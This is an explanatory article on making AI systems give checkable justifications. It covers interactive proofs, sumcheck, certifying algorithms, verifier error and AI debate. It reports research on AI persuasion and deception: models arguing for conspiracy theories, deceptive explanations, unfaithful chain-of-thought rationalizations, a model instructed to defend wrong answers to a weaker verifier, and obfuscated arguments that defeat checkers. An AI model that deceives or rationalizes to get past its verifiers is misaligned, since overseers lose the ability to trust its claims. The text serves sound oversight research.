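# Requiring AI systems to give justifications that can be checked

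## What makes a justification checkable

A justification is checkable if someone can use it to test whether a claim holds, whatever the motives or abilities of the person or machine that gave it. The idea comes from mathematics and computer science, where a short calculation can often confirm an answer that was very hard to find. AI researchers have taken it up because AI systems now produce proofs, programs and recommendations that their users could not have produced and often cannot judge by reading. Asking such a system for its reasons is not enough, because a system that is good enough at giving reasons can also give them for a wrong answer. Some researchers therefore propose that people should act on an AI system's claim only when a less capable party can verify the reasons for it.

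### Why a convincing argument can be weak evidence

Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *The Bottom Line* describes an auction of two sealed boxes, one of which holds a diamond. Signs such as a blue stamp or a shiny surface are imperfect evidence of which box holds it. The owner of box B outbids the owner of box A to hire a "clever arguer", who first writes at the bottom of a page that box B contains the diamond, then fills the space above with every sign that favours B and leaves out every sign that favours A. Even if every sign on the page is real, the conclusion depends only on who bid more. An argument like this one, built to make an already chosen conclusion look justified, is a rationalization.

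Bayes' rule shows how much a listener should learn from it. On hearing a convincing argument for a claim, the listener should multiply the odds that the claim is true by this ratio:

P(convincing argument | claim true) / P(convincing argument | claim false)

Suppose an advocate can build a convincing case for 90 percent of true claims and 30 percent of false ones. A convincing case is then three times as likely for a true claim as for a false one, so a listener who began at even odds should end up 75 percent confident after hearing one. If the advocate improves and can build a convincing case for 99 percent of true claims and 95 percent of false ones, the ratio drops from 3 to about 1.04, and the same listener should end up 51 percent confident. The listener learns almost nothing from the better arguments. When the advocate can argue equally well for a decision and for its opposite, the ratio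 is 1, and the quality of the argument is no evidence of which is right.

People with an interest in the outcome can still be worth listening to, because plenty of false claims are hard to argue for. Yudkowsky's essay ends by noting that even the world's cleverest arguer may point out that the Sun is shining. The value of such arguments depends on how hard it is to make a false claim convincing, and for current AI systems it often seems not to be very hard. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) asked 1,092 Americans to name a conspiracy theory they were unsure about and then discuss it with a version of the language model GPT-4o that had its safeguards removed. The model argued for the theory with some participants and against it with others. On a scale from 0 to 100, belief rose by 13.6 points in the first group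 and fell by 12.1 in the second, and the difference in size between these changes was small enough to be due to chance. An automated fact-check rated about nine in ten of the theories false, yet participants rated the arguments in favour as slightly stronger than those against.

These participants had no firm view and may be easier to persuade than most people. Results also differed between models in a later experiment by the same team. Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4 all moved belief in the theories substantially in both directions, while GPT-5.2 usually argued against the theories even when instructed to promote them. That is reassuring about GPT-5.2, but listeners can rely on it only if they know which model they are talking to and how its developer trained it, which they can't learn from the argument itself. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) found in *Deceptive Explanations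 by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* that a model's deceptive explanations of news headlines changed readers' beliefs more than its honest ones did.

### A small example: 8051

Arithmetic offers a different kind of reason. In *A Tale of Two Sieves*, Pomerance (1996) recalls a school mathematics contest, around 1960, that gave entrants five minutes to factor the number 8051. That was enough time to try every possible divisor up to about 90, but Pomerance spent a couple of minutes looking for a shortcut, started trying divisors too late and missed the problem. The shortcut was to notice that 8051 is 8100 − 49, or 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7)(90 + 7), or 83 × 97.

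Anyone who sees the equation 83 × 97 = 8051 can confirm with one multiplication that 8051 is composite (a product of two smaller whole numbers). Finding the factors by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions. The gap widens quickly for larger numbers. In 1994 the quadratic sieve, Pomerance's factoring method, split a 129-digit number that *Scientific American* had once estimated to be safe for 40 quadrillion years, and confirming the result still took one multiplication. People can check the factors without knowing who ran the method or why. As Pomerance points out, they can also use a factoring method without proving that it works in general, because it is so easy to check that one number divides another.

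Computer scientists have standard names for the parts of this exchange. The *prover* makes a claim and offers support for it. It is usually the more capable party, and nobody has to trust it. The *verifier*, which is trusted and usually weaker, accepts or rejects the claim. Here the prover is whoever announces that 8051 is composite, and the verifier could be a child with a pencil. The numbers 83 and 97 form a *certificate*, an object attached to a claim that lets a fixed procedure confirm it. The procedure here is to check that both are whole numbers greater than 1 and that their product is 8051.

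*Learning to Give Checkable Answers with Prover-Verifier Games* (Anil, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) defines two properties of a good procedure in terms of what provers can do. A procedure is *complete* if, for every true claim, some prover can get the verifier to accept it, and *sound* if no prover can get the verifier to accept a false claim. (In logic, by contrast, a deductive system is sound if everything provable in it is true, and complete if everything true is provable.) Soundness is much harder to achieve because it must hold for every possible prover, including ones cleverer than the verifier's designer. Many procedures fall slightly short of it, and the chance that the verifier accepts a false claim is called the *soundness error*.

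The factoring check is complete because every composite number has factors that a prover can show. It is also sound, as the prime number 8053 illustrates. A prover who claims that 8053 is composite must supply two factors, but no two whole numbers greater than 1 multiply to 8053. If the prover offers 61 and 132, multiplying them gives 8052, which exposes the error however persuasive the prover is. In terms of Bayes' rule, the soundness error is the denominator of the likelihood ratio, and here it is zero.

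The details of the procedure matter, though. If the verifier doesn't check that both factors are greater than 1, the prover could offer 1 × 8053 = 8053. The arithmetic is correct, so the verifier would accept that 8053 is composite, even though it is prime.

Accepting a justification establishes the claim, but rejecting one does not show that the claim is false. A prover who offers 61 and 132 as factors of 8051 should be rejected, because their product is 8052, but 8051 is still composite. Nor does failing to find factors of 8053 show that it is prime. Proving that requires a different kind of certificate, which exists but takes more work to understand.

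Some yes-or-no problems have simple certificates for both answers. *Certifying Algorithms* (McConnell, Mehlhorn and colleagues, 2010), a survey of programs that attach a certificate to every output, opens with a problem that amounts to asking whether a host can divide guests between two tables so that no two enemies sit together. If so, the seating plan proves it. If not, the program can point to a ring containing an odd number of guests, each an enemy of the next. The simplest such ring is three mutual enemies, two of whom would have to share a table. To check this answer, the host must understand why such a ring rules out a seating plan, but need not know how the program found it or that every impossible guest list contains one. McConnell and colleagues insist on this understanding, because even a short checking program may be of little use to someone who cannot see what its approval proves.

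### Explanations, persuasion and justification

There are several ways to answer someone who asks why they should believe that 8051 is composite. "I tried the primes in order until one of them divided it" is a causal explanation, because it describes what produced the speaker's belief. Another speaker might say that the number appeared in a contest, and that nobody sets a factoring problem with no factors to find. This is a reasonable persuasive argument, but it would have been just as convincing if a misprint had changed the number to 8053, which is prime. The equation 83 × 97 = 8051 is a checkable justification, because it shows that the claim holds and no such equation exists for 8053.

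Philosophers make a related distinction between reasons that favour an action and reasons that move someone to take it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2016) gives the example of a Chancellor who introduces a tax on sugary drinks. One reason in favour of the tax is that it will reduce child obesity. A corrupt Chancellor might instead introduce it because her husband's company sells low-sugar drinks. This motive explains her decision but doesn't justify it. The effect on obesity would help justify the tax even if she never considered it.

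People often want both kinds of reason, and a good account can supply both. According to a well-known story, the mathematician Frank Nelson Cole announced the factors of 2⁶⁷ − 1 in 1903 by working out the number on a blackboard, multiplying 193,707,721 by 761,838,257,287, and sitting down without a word. Corry, in *Hunting Prime Numbers*, doubts that Cole was silent, because the American Mathematical Society's record of the talk includes his ideas about how to find the factors. Those ideas would have interested anyone hoping to factor the next number, but the audience did not need them to accept Cole's result.

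The explanation is the hard part to get from a language model. Many models write out a "chain of thought", a series of reasoning steps, before they answer, but these steps are not always an accurate record of how the model reached its answer. Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025), in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in the Wild Is Not Always Faithful*, tested this with 4,834 pairs of opposite questions. In one pair, Gemini 2.5 Flash had to say whether the Ajay River, in India, is south of Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. It compared hemispheres and correctly said no. When asked whether Salar de Arizaro is south of the Ajay River, it didn't compare hemispheres, reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and said no again. It gave this wrong answer in 126 of 200 attempts.

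The team counted a pair as unfaithful only if the model's accuracy on the two versions differed by at least half and the error matched a general lean towards yes or no on questions of that type. The rate ranged from 13 percent of pairs for GPT-4o-mini down to 0.04 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking. The cause is uncertain. Rewording a question may simply change which facts a model recalls, but Arcuschin and colleagues also found traces of the bias inside the models before the reasoning began, which suggests that at least some of the arguments were rationalizations. A reader can still check where the salt flat is on a map without knowing why the model answered as it did.

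A sound check works on rationalizations for the same reason. Suppose someone bribes a prover to declare 8051 composite. The prover agrees before looking at the number, then searches for factors to support the conclusion and finds 83 and 97. This is as clearly a rationalization as the clever arguer's page about box B, but it is also a valid proof. The check uses only the claim and the certificate, so the prover's motive cannot make a good certificate fail or a bad one pass.

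Passing the check therefore reveals nothing about the prover's motive. An honest prover and a bribed one who give the same two numbers get the same verdict, however carefully the checker multiplies them. Likewise, the corrupt Chancellor could present a flawless proof that her tax reduces obesity. People who want to know whether an AI system is pursuing some aim of its own need other evidence, such as its behaviour in many different situations or an examination of its internal workings.

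### Proposals for AI systems

Researchers have tried to bring the advantages of the factoring example to AI in three main ways. *Interactive proofs* let a weak verifier question a powerful prover, often at random and over several rounds, so that a false claim is unlikely to be accepted. *Legibility training* rewards a model for writing answers that a weaker checker can grade correctly. OpenAI's *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of language model outputs* (2024) applied this method to school mathematics problems. *Formal certificates* are proofs in a language so exact that a small program can confirm every step.

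Max Tegmark and Steve Omohundro make an ambitious case for formal certificates in *Provably safe systems* (2023). They would have a powerful, untrusted AI find a proof that a system is safe. People would then need to understand only the program that checks the proof and the *specification*, the precise statement of what the proof must show. Some projects already divide the work this way. *Zero-Trust Formal Methods* (2026) describes one in which Claude Opus 5.5 and a few other models wrote all the proofs and code, while a human set the aims and reviewed the specifications. The team accepted the models' work only when a proof assistant (software that checks formal proofs) or another verified checker accepted it.

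*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) notes that classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that carries out every check exactly. But people get tired, and language models misread. *Trust but Verify* (2026) warns that a model working near the limit of its competence may reject valid arguments or miss the flaw in bad ones. Evaluators should therefore measure the soundness error of these verifiers, which is how often they accept false claims. The tests should include provers that are trying to get false claims accepted, since a checker that catches honest mistakes may still miss deliberate deception.

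A check may cover only part of a decision. Suppose a bank refuses a loan because the applicant earns less than its minimum. Comparing the applicant's payslips with the minimum can confirm that the rule applies. There is no comparable test of whether the minimum is sensible or whether this applicant deserved an exception, and that may be what the applicant disputes.

A model that may give only certified answers must withhold true ones it cannot certify. McConnell and colleagues knew of more than 100 certifying algorithms in 2010, but also of many problems for which nobody had found one. Training a model to be checkable as well as correct can also make it less accurate than training it for correctness alone, a loss that researchers call the *legibility tax*.

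## Theory: what a weak verifier can learn from an untrusted prover

Many claims have no certificate as short as the factors of 8051, or none that anyone knows of. In 1985 Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff, and separately László Babai, introduced interactive proofs, in which a verifier questions the prover. A verifier can check some claims this way even when their written proofs would be far too long to read.

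### Proof by questioning

A graph is a set of points with lines joining some of them. Two graphs are isomorphic if relabelling the points of one turns it into the other. A prover can show that two graphs are isomorphic by giving the relabelling, which the verifier can check line by line. Showing that no relabelling works is harder, because for graphs with 20 points there are about 2.4 × 10¹⁸ possible relabellings to rule out.

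Czerner, Esparza and Winslow (2026), in *iSMC*, illustrate interactive proofs with a protocol that avoids this search. The verifier tosses a coin to pick one of the two graphs, shuffles its labels at random, and shows the result to the prover, which must say which graph was picked. Suppose one graph is a hexagon and the other is two separate triangles. Both have six points and six lines, but an honest prover always answers correctly, because shuffling labels cannot split one connected piece into two. In larger graphs the difference can be much subtler, and perhaps only the prover can find it.

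Now suppose that both graphs are hexagons and the prover is lying. A shuffled copy of one looks exactly like a shuffled copy of the other, so the prover can only guess, with a 1/2 chance of being wrong. The verifier repeats the test with a fresh coin toss each time and rejects the claim after any wrong answer. A lying prover passes *k* rounds with probability 1/2ᵏ, which is 1 in 1,048,576 for 20 rounds.

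An honest prover always passes, so a pass after 20 rounds is at least a million times more likely for a true claim than for a false one. For the practised advocate in the Bayes' rule example, that ratio was about 1.04. Being cleverer doesn't help the prover cheat, because it would need to know how the coin fell. The verifier learns that the graphs differ but may not learn how. A written record of the exchange wouldn't convince anyone else, since the two parties could have agreed the answers beforehand.

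Garvía Bosshard, Bootle and Sprenger (2024), in *Formal Verification of the Sumcheck Protocol*, define completeness and soundness for interactive proofs in a way that leaves some room for error:

- **Completeness:** if the claim is true, the honest prover gets the verifier to accept with probability at least 1 − *c*.
- **Soundness:** if the claim is false, no prover can get the verifier to accept with probability greater than *s*.

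Here *c* is the completeness error and *s* is the soundness error, and *s* must be smaller than 1 − *c*. The verifier's running time must be polynomial, meaning it grows no faster than some fixed power of the claim's length. The graph protocol has *c* = 0 and *s* = 1/2ᵏ. The probabilities come entirely from the verifier's random choices.

In Babai's version, the prover sees the verifier's coin tosses. That would ruin the graph protocol, since a prover that saw the coin could always name the right graph. Public coins can still work if the verifier tosses them only after the prover has committed to an answer.

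### The sumcheck protocol

The standard example is the sumcheck protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan published in 1992. It lets a verifier check a claimed sum of a polynomial's values over a great many inputs without adding up the values itself.

When each variable is 0 or 1, the polynomial g(x₁, x₂) = x₁x₂ + x₂ has the values g(0,0) = 0, g(0,1) = 1, g(1,0) = 0 and g(1,1) = 2, so the true sum is 3. The protocol works modulo 101, so each number is replaced by its remainder after division by 101. For example, 190 becomes 89.

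The prover first announces the sum. It then sums g over x₂ only, leaving x₁ as an unknown X, and sends the resulting polynomial. An honest prover sends g(X,0) + g(X,1) = X + 1. The verifier checks that the polynomial is a straight line, since x₁ appears in g only to the first power, and that its values at 0 and 1 add up to the announced sum. Here the values are 1 and 2, which add up to the announced 3.

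The verifier then picks a random number from 0 to 100, say 37, and substitutes it for X. The line X + 1 gives 38, so the prover is committed to a smaller claim, that g(37,0) + g(37,1) = 38. In the next round the prover sends g(37,X), which is 38X. Its values at 0 and 1 add to 38, as they should. The verifier picks another random number, say 5, and calculates 38 × 5 = 190, which leaves a remainder of 89 when divided by 101. Finally, it works out g(37,5) for itself, also gets 89, and accepts.

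A prover that claims the sum is 4 can't send X + 1, because its values at 0 and 1 add up to 3. It might send 2X + 1 instead, which passes the check because 1 + 3 = 4. The table shows what happens to both provers under the same random choices.

| Step | Honest prover, claiming 3 | Cheating prover, claiming 4 |
|---|---|---|
| Message in round 1 | X + 1 | 2X + 1 |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 1 + 2 = 3 | 1 + 3 = 4 |
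| Value at the random point 37 | 38 | 75 |
| Message in round 2 | 38X | 75X |
| Values at 0 and 1 | 0 + 38 = 38 | 0 + 75 = 75 |
| Value at the random point 5 | 89 | 72 |
| Verifier's own value of g(37,5) | 89, so it accepts | 89, so it rejects |

The lines 2X + 1 and X + 1 agree at only one of the 101 possible points, X = 0. If the verifier happens to pick 0, the cheating prover's next claim is true and it can answer honestly from then on. Otherwise the prover still has a false claim to defend, and any false line it sends in round 2 agrees with the true one at no more than one point. The chance of escaping is therefore at most 1/101 in each round, so the total soundness error is at most 2/101, or about 2 percent. The exact figure for the best cheating strategy is slightly lower, at 201/10,201. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues state the general bound as the number of variables times the polynomial's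 degree, divided by the size of the number system. They note that the bound also holds using the highest degree in any single variable, which here is 1.

The protocol is useful only for larger sums, since the verifier can easily add four numbers itself. With 50 variables, there are about 10¹⁵ values to add, but the verifier needs only 50 rounds and a single evaluation of the polynomial. A larger prime makes the soundness error negligible. If each variable appears only to the first power, working modulo the prime 2⁶¹ − 1 brings the error below one in 10¹⁶.

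The prover must send its line before it learns which number the verifier will pick. If the cheating prover had known that the verifier would pick 37, it could have sent 84X + 61. The values of this line at 0 and 1 add up to 4 modulo 101, and its value at 37 is 38, which is the correct value for the next round. The prover could then have answered everything else honestly and won.

Deployed systems have failed on details of this kind. Garvía Bosshard and colleagues list several errors in the analysis or use of modern proof systems. In one, which affected the cryptocurrency Zcash, the public setup data contained extra information that made the system insecure. In another, a published recipe for replacing the verifier's random numbers with numbers computed from the prover's messages left some values out of the computation, and several implementations that followed it had the same weakness. In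 response, Garvía Bosshard and colleagues proved the sumcheck protocol's error bound in the proof assistant Isabelle.

### How far questioning can reach

Sumcheck matters well beyond arithmetic because logical statements can be turned into polynomials. With 1 for true and 0 for false, "not x" becomes 1 − x, "x and y" becomes xy, and "x or y" becomes x + y − xy. Suppose a logical formula describes a railway junction and is true exactly when two conflicting signals both show green. To prove that this can happen, someone need only give one setting of the switches. To prove that it can't, a prover can use sumcheck to show that the polynomial's values over all the settings add up to 0. (The prime must exceed the number of settings, so that a positive total cannot wrap round to 0.)

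Adi Shamir extended the method to its limit with the theorem IP = PSPACE, published in 1992, which proved that two classes of problems are the same. IP contains the yes-or-no problems for which a polynomial-time verifier can check a "yes" by questioning a single prover. PSPACE contains the yes-or-no problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes.

One problem in PSPACE is whether the first player can force a win in a board game with a limited number of moves. A written proof might have to list a reply to every possible line of play, and the list can double in length with each extra move. An interactive proof lets a verifier confirm that the win exists, even if the verifier could never read that list and plays the game badly. The prover can be arbitrarily stronger than the verifier without becoming any harder to check. The theorem also implies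 that questioning one prover cannot establish "yes" answers to problems outside PSPACE.

### What the prover has to pay

These results put no limit on the work that an honest prover must do. In the example with 50 variables, the verifier avoids adding up 10¹⁵ values only because the prover adds them up. An AI developer would gain little from a proof system that made every answer take a trillion times more computation to produce.

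Goldwasser, Yael Tauman Kalai and Guy Rothblum addressed this with *doubly-efficient* interactive proofs, in which the honest prover runs in polynomial time and the verifier does much less work. As Chen, Kalai and Xi explain in *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), the amount of work depends on the computation's size, which is its total number of elementary steps, and its depth, which is the length of the longest chain of steps that must each wait for the one before. The prover's work is polynomial in the size, while the verifier's grows roughly with the length of the input plus the depth. Each additional unit of verifier work halves the soundness error.

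Multiplying two 10,000 by 10,000 tables of numbers by the schoolbook method takes a trillion multiplications, but they can all happen at once, and the additions that follow need a chain of only about 14 steps. The verifier therefore does about as much work as it takes to read the tables. If each step of a computation depends on the one before it, this theorem saves the verifier little or no work.

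Practical systems took longer to develop than the theory. In *State of the Art Report*, a survey of verified computation, Woodcock, Andersen and colleagues (2022) reported that provers still required so much computation that existing systems seemed limited to small, specialised computations. More recently, Czerner and colleagues built iSMC, a model checker, which is a program that determines whether a system such as a circuit design has a required property. A solver finds the answer and records the operations that led to it. The verifier turns this record into polynomials and requests their values at random points from the prover, so it never has to rerun the operations.

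The team tested iSMC on 53 hardware problems that it could finish within 15 minutes. The verifier never needed more than 3.6 seconds and was on average 33 times faster than the prover. The chance of accepting a wrong answer was at most about 1 in 4 million. The prover was slower than a conventional tool. iSMC's solver took 5.84 times as long on average as NuSMV, an established model checker that gives no certificate, and solving and answering the verifier's questions together took about twice as long as solving alone. Multiplying the two averages suggests that a certified answer takes on the order of ten times as long as an uncertified one. Much of the gap arises because iSMC doesn't use a standard shortcut, which nobody has worked out how to certify directly.

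Czerner and colleagues also describe a version that works through the record in the opposite order, so that the prover can discard data as it goes. Together with other improvements, this cut memory use to about a sixteenth of what earlier software needed. But in this version the prover receives random numbers before it commits to its polynomials, which is what made the false line 84X + 61 possible. The guarantee holds only if the prover forgets each question before the next one. The team considers that reasonable for software that may be faulty but isn't malicious, though it would be a poor assumption about an AI system that might be trying to deceive its verifier.

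### When the computation includes human judgement

Sumcheck and its descendants require the whole computation in mathematical form. Many tasks people want AI systems to do include steps that nobody can write that way, such as deciding whether a lease clause is fair. Theorists represent such a step as an *oracle*, a black box that returns an answer to each question. An oracle can also represent a large external database. A theorem *relativizes* if it still holds when computations can consult any oracle, and the usual proof of IP = PSPACE fails in that setting. Chen and colleagues cite the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team, which holds that an interactive proof result must relativize to be relevant to AI safety.

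Debate between two opposing provers does relativize, but it requires the provers to be equally able and one of them to be truthful. Chen and colleagues ask whether a single untrusted prover could be enough. Earlier work by Barbara, Chiesa and Guan showed that one prover isn't enough for every task, because if the result depends on every oracle answer, a verifier who skips any of them can be fooled. Chen and colleagues therefore look for tasks with helpful structure.

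Their main assumption is *robustness*. A computation is robust at level ε if its result stays the same whenever no more than a fraction ε of the oracle's answers are wrong, whichever answers those are. The simplest of their protocols for robust tasks has three steps:

1. The prover carries out the whole computation, lists every question to the oracle with its answer, and sends the verifier a short cryptographic fingerprint of the list. It cannot feasibly change an entry afterwards without being caught.
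2. The prover gives a short cryptographic proof that it has a list with this fingerprint, and that the answers on the list lead to the claimed result.
3. The verifier picks 2/ε entries at random and has the prover reveal them. It puts those questions to the oracle and rejects the claim if any answer differs.

Suppose a task involves 10,000 human judgements and is robust at the 1 percent level, meaning that the result is still right if no more than 1 percent of the listed answers are false. The verifier asks people only 200 questions, and would ask the same number if the task involved a million judgements. If more than 1 percent of the answers are false, the probability that all 200 checks miss them is about 13 percent. The theorem gives a conservative overall soundness error of one half, which repetition reduces. With about 1,375 questions in a single run, the chance of missing the false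 answers would fall to one in a million.

The guarantee covers provers with realistic computing power, which cannot break the cryptography. Chen and colleagues also give protocols that hold against provers with unlimited computing power. These need more interaction, and more questions to the oracle when later questions depend on earlier answers, because an early false answer can change what the prover should have asked next. The prover sends checksums of its lists at the start so that it can't secretly switch lists partway through.

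Another protocol drops robustness and instead assumes that the oracle is a low-degree polynomial. The prover commits to one polynomial that encodes its questions and another that encodes the answers. The verifier picks a random point, asks the oracle the question encoded there, and compares the reply with the answer polynomial. As in sumcheck, one question is enough because a false polynomial agrees with the true one at very few points. But that question is almost never part of the original task. A database can answer it if someone has extended the data into a polynomial, but a person judging the clauses of a lease can't, because a point between two clauses has no meaning to them.

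Robustness is also a strong condition. Chen and colleagues open with a long legal contract in which every passage must be correct. If one passage in 10,000 is bad and the prover lists it as good, that single false answer reverses the verdict, and 200 random checks have only a 2 percent chance of finding it. They suggest that tasks could be made robust through redundancy, for instance by taking the majority view of several people. This helps with scattered human errors, but a dishonest prover can choose which answers to falsify. If three people judge each passage, two false answers out of 30,000 are enough to hide the bad one. Robustness is better suited to questions with a wide margin, such as whether most of the passages are in plain English when nearly all of them are.

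Honest provers can fail too when the oracle is a person, because an AI system would have to predict most of that person's answers without asking. If it predicts 99 percent of them correctly, all 200 checked answers match only about 13 percent of the time, so the verifier usually rejects a correct result. A more lenient rule could allow a few mismatches, but the verifier would then need more questions to tell honest mistakes from deliberate ones.

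Chen and colleagues leave open which realistic tasks are robust and whether the protocols would run efficiently in practice. Their verifier also needs a description of the computation, even if it is too weak to run it itself. They leave for future work the tasks that people don't know how to do at all, which may include some of the most valuable uses of AI.

### Verifiers who make mistakes

Chen and colleagues use human judgement only as the oracle, where it counts as correct by definition. When people do the checking themselves, small error rates add up. If each of 50 checks goes wrong independently 1 percent of the time, at least one goes wrong about 39 percent of the time. If a single failed check is enough for rejection, a true claim could be rejected about that often.

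*Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* works out what such a verifier would need in order to keep a guarantee. The claim must be definitely true or false, and it must stay fixed during the review. For each check, whoever designs the review must also justify three numbers:

- *q*, the highest probability that a false claim passes when the person carries out the check correctly
- *c*, the lowest probability that the person does carry it out correctly
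- *a*, the lowest probability that an honest AI system gives an answer good enough to pass

In the worst case, every mistake in checking lets a false claim through, so a false claim passes one check with probability at most 1 − *c*(1 − *q*). The person accepts a claim only after it passes enough checks to bring the product of these bounds below a chosen limit, such as 5 percent. This keeps the probability of ever accepting a false claim below that limit, however the AI system adapts its answers. A true claim is certain to survive only if every answer is adequate and every check is correct, so its guaranteed chance of acceptance is the product of all the values of *a* and *c*. Each extra check lowers both the bound on accepting a false claim and the guaranteed chance of accepting a true one. For some tasks, no number of checks makes the first low enough while keeping the second high enough.

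For example, a person can check a claimed product of two matrices, or tables of numbers, without repeating the multiplication. A test due to Rusins Freivalds multiplies both sides of the claimed equation by a random column of 0s and 1s and compares the results. A wrong product passes at most half the time. With *c* and *a* both close to 99 percent, five tests accept a false claim at most 3.3 percent of the time and a true claim at least 91 percent of the time. Four tests would accept too many false claims to meet the 5 percent target, and six would reject too many true ones to meet the 90 percent target. A single exact multiplication also misses the 5 percent target, because the person is assumed to make a mistake in the longer task up to 6.2 percent of the time. These reliability figures are illustrative, and a somewhat easier multiplication would reverse the comparison.

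The other example is closer to ordinary work. An organizer wants to know whether a conference schedule meets 100 separate requirements for avoiding clashes. If there is a single clash, checking one requirement at random has only a 1 in 100 chance of exposing it. If the organizer carries out 90 percent of checks correctly, reaching the 5 percent target takes 332 passes in a row. If only one check in five is random and the rest follow up on whatever looks suspicious, it takes 1,663. The guaranteed chance that a good schedule will pass them all is practically zero. An organizer who made no mistakes could settle the matter by checking all 100 requirements once.

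Sumcheck does so much better because polynomials spread an error out. Two different lines disagree on at least 100 of 101 points, so almost any random question exposes the false one. But a schedule with one clash may match a good schedule everywhere else, and an argument with one bad step may be sound in every other line. Turning the argument into polynomials would fix this, but that requires a formal statement of the claim, and the guarantee covers only what the statement includes. If the organizer's list leaves out wheelchair access, a schedule can pass every check and still shut out some speakers.

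The reliability figure *c* is especially hard to establish. It must hold after every possible exchange, including those in which the AI system presents accurate answers in a way that makes the check harder, so an average success rate from a trial with cooperative systems would not be enough to establish it. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* reports no tests on people, so nobody yet knows what values of *c* a human reviewer could sustain.

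The paper does report simulations in which one language model questioned another. These were free-form conversations without the prescribed checks, so the theorems don't apply to them. On 198 difficult science questions, Claude Haiku 4.5 accepted 67 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's correct first answers and 15 percent of its wrong ones. By Bayes' rule, someone who gave an answer even odds of being correct should be about 82 percent confident in it after Haiku accepts it. When the experimenters told Sonnet to defend a wrong answer, Haiku accepted 12 of 198. It accepted 18 when they also told Sonnet to keep up a convincing defence and said that the verifier was a smaller model, though the increase could be due to chance.

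On harder questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test that covers many academic subjects, GPT-5.5 answered and Gemini 3.1 Pro checked its answers. Gemini accepted 73 percent of the correct first answers and 37 percent of the wrong ones, so its approval should raise an answer's chance of being correct from 50 percent to only about 67 percent. Haiku did worse on the same questions, accepting 25 percent of Sonnet's correct answers and 32 percent of its wrong ones. That difference may be due to chance, but Haiku's approval was no evidence that an answer was correct.

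## Theory: setting two provers against each other

Random checks are a poor way to find one bad passage in a contract with 10,000 passages, but someone who knows where it is can point to it. In debate, a second AI system has the job of pointing out such flaws. *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed this method for supervising AI systems on questions that depend partly on human judgment and are too hard for people to judge directly.

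### How a debate proceeds

Two AI systems receive the same question and each choose an answer, possibly the same one. They then take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the system that gave the most true and useful information. Only one can win, and the developer trains both on the results. The developer hopes they learn to give true answers because an opponent could refute a false one.

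For example, suppose the judge asks where to go on holiday. Alice says Alaska and Bob says Bali, which the judge prefers because it is warmer. Alice objects that the judge's passport won't arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice can't answer that, Bob wins. The debate never covers beaches or the weather in February, because each side picks the single line of argument most likely to win. Alice can't switch to Hawaii, because that would concede that Alaska was not the best answer.

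The same method works for questions with exact answers. Suppose Alice claims there are 7 prime numbers from 1 to 16, when there are 6. She must split the range in half and give a count for each half, and the two counts must add up to her total. Bob picks the half he disputes, and Alice splits that half the same way.

| Disputed range | True number of primes | Alice's claim | Her figures for the two halves |
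|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 16 | 6 | 7 | 4 and 3 |
| 9 to 16 | 2 | 3 | 1 and 2 |
| 13 to 16 | 1 | 2 | 1 and 1 |
| 15 to 16 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 0 |
| 15 | 0 | 1 | none, so the judge checks |

The judge sees that 15 is 3 × 5, and Alice loses. She could have put the lie elsewhere, but whenever a total is false, at least one of its halves is false too. With the numbers up to a billion, 30 splits are enough to get down to a single number.

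As in sumcheck, Alice must commit to her figures before she knows which one Bob will challenge. Commitment also helped the honest side in a small test by Irving and colleagues. Two programs argued about a handwritten digit before a judge program that was given only six of its pixels. The honest side won 89 percent of games when the liar had to name its false digit at the start, and 74 percent when it didn't.

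### What optimal play can decide

Irving and colleagues proved that for every problem in PSPACE there is a polynomial-time judge for whom optimal debate gives the right answer. Questioning a single prover can solve the same class of problems, but the proof for debate is much simpler. To settle whether the first player can force a win in a board game, Alice and Bob play it, with Alice going first. If a forced win exists, Alice has a winning reply to everything Bob does; otherwise Bob can always stop her. The judge only has to know the rules and see who won. This argument doesn't use polynomials, so it still works when the judge relies on an oracle such as human opinion.

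The judge may need to read very little. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) describes a debate in which Alice writes down the result of every elementary step in a computation and Bob names one step that he says is wrong. For a computation of a million steps, the judge reads 20 bits to learn which step Bob named and 3 more to check that step.

Optimal play is a strong assumption, though. Both theorems give the debaters unlimited computing power, so each always finds the best move. In the prime-counting debate, numbers of up to 100 digits would need only about 330 splits, but Bob has to count primes to know which half contains the lie, and the fastest method that Irving and colleagues cite would take around 10⁵⁰ steps. The theorem also assumes a judge who applies a fixed procedure without mistakes. Irving and colleagues call the result an analogy,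 and say that debate depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which only experiments can test.

### Flaws that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described debates between people about physics problems. Some debaters used a way of lying that was easy to use and very hard to refute, called an *obfuscated argument*. Both debaters know that the conclusion of such an argument is false, but neither can tell which step is wrong.

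If an argument has 100 steps, one of them false, and neither debater can locate the false step, Bob can do no better than pick a step at random, which gives him a 1 percent chance of finding it. To have a 95 percent chance, he would need to check 95 different steps. Finding that a randomly chosen step is correct is also very weak evidence for the whole argument. The step would always pass if the argument were correct, and it passes 99 percent of the time in this flawed one, so the likelihood ratio is only about 1.01.

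Such arguments are easy to construct. Suppose Alice must defend the false claim that a drug is safe. She picks a statement that neither debater can settle, such as that the drug blocks a certain enzyme. She then asserts that the drug blocks the enzyme, and that if it does, it is safe. Because the drug is unsafe, exactly one of these assertions is false. (In logic, an "if" statement is false only when its first part is true and its second part is false.) But Bob can't tell which one without knowing whether the drug blocks the enzyme. With slightly more careful wording, Alice can keep splitting every assertion in the same way, so that after seven rounds she has 128 assertions and still only one is false.

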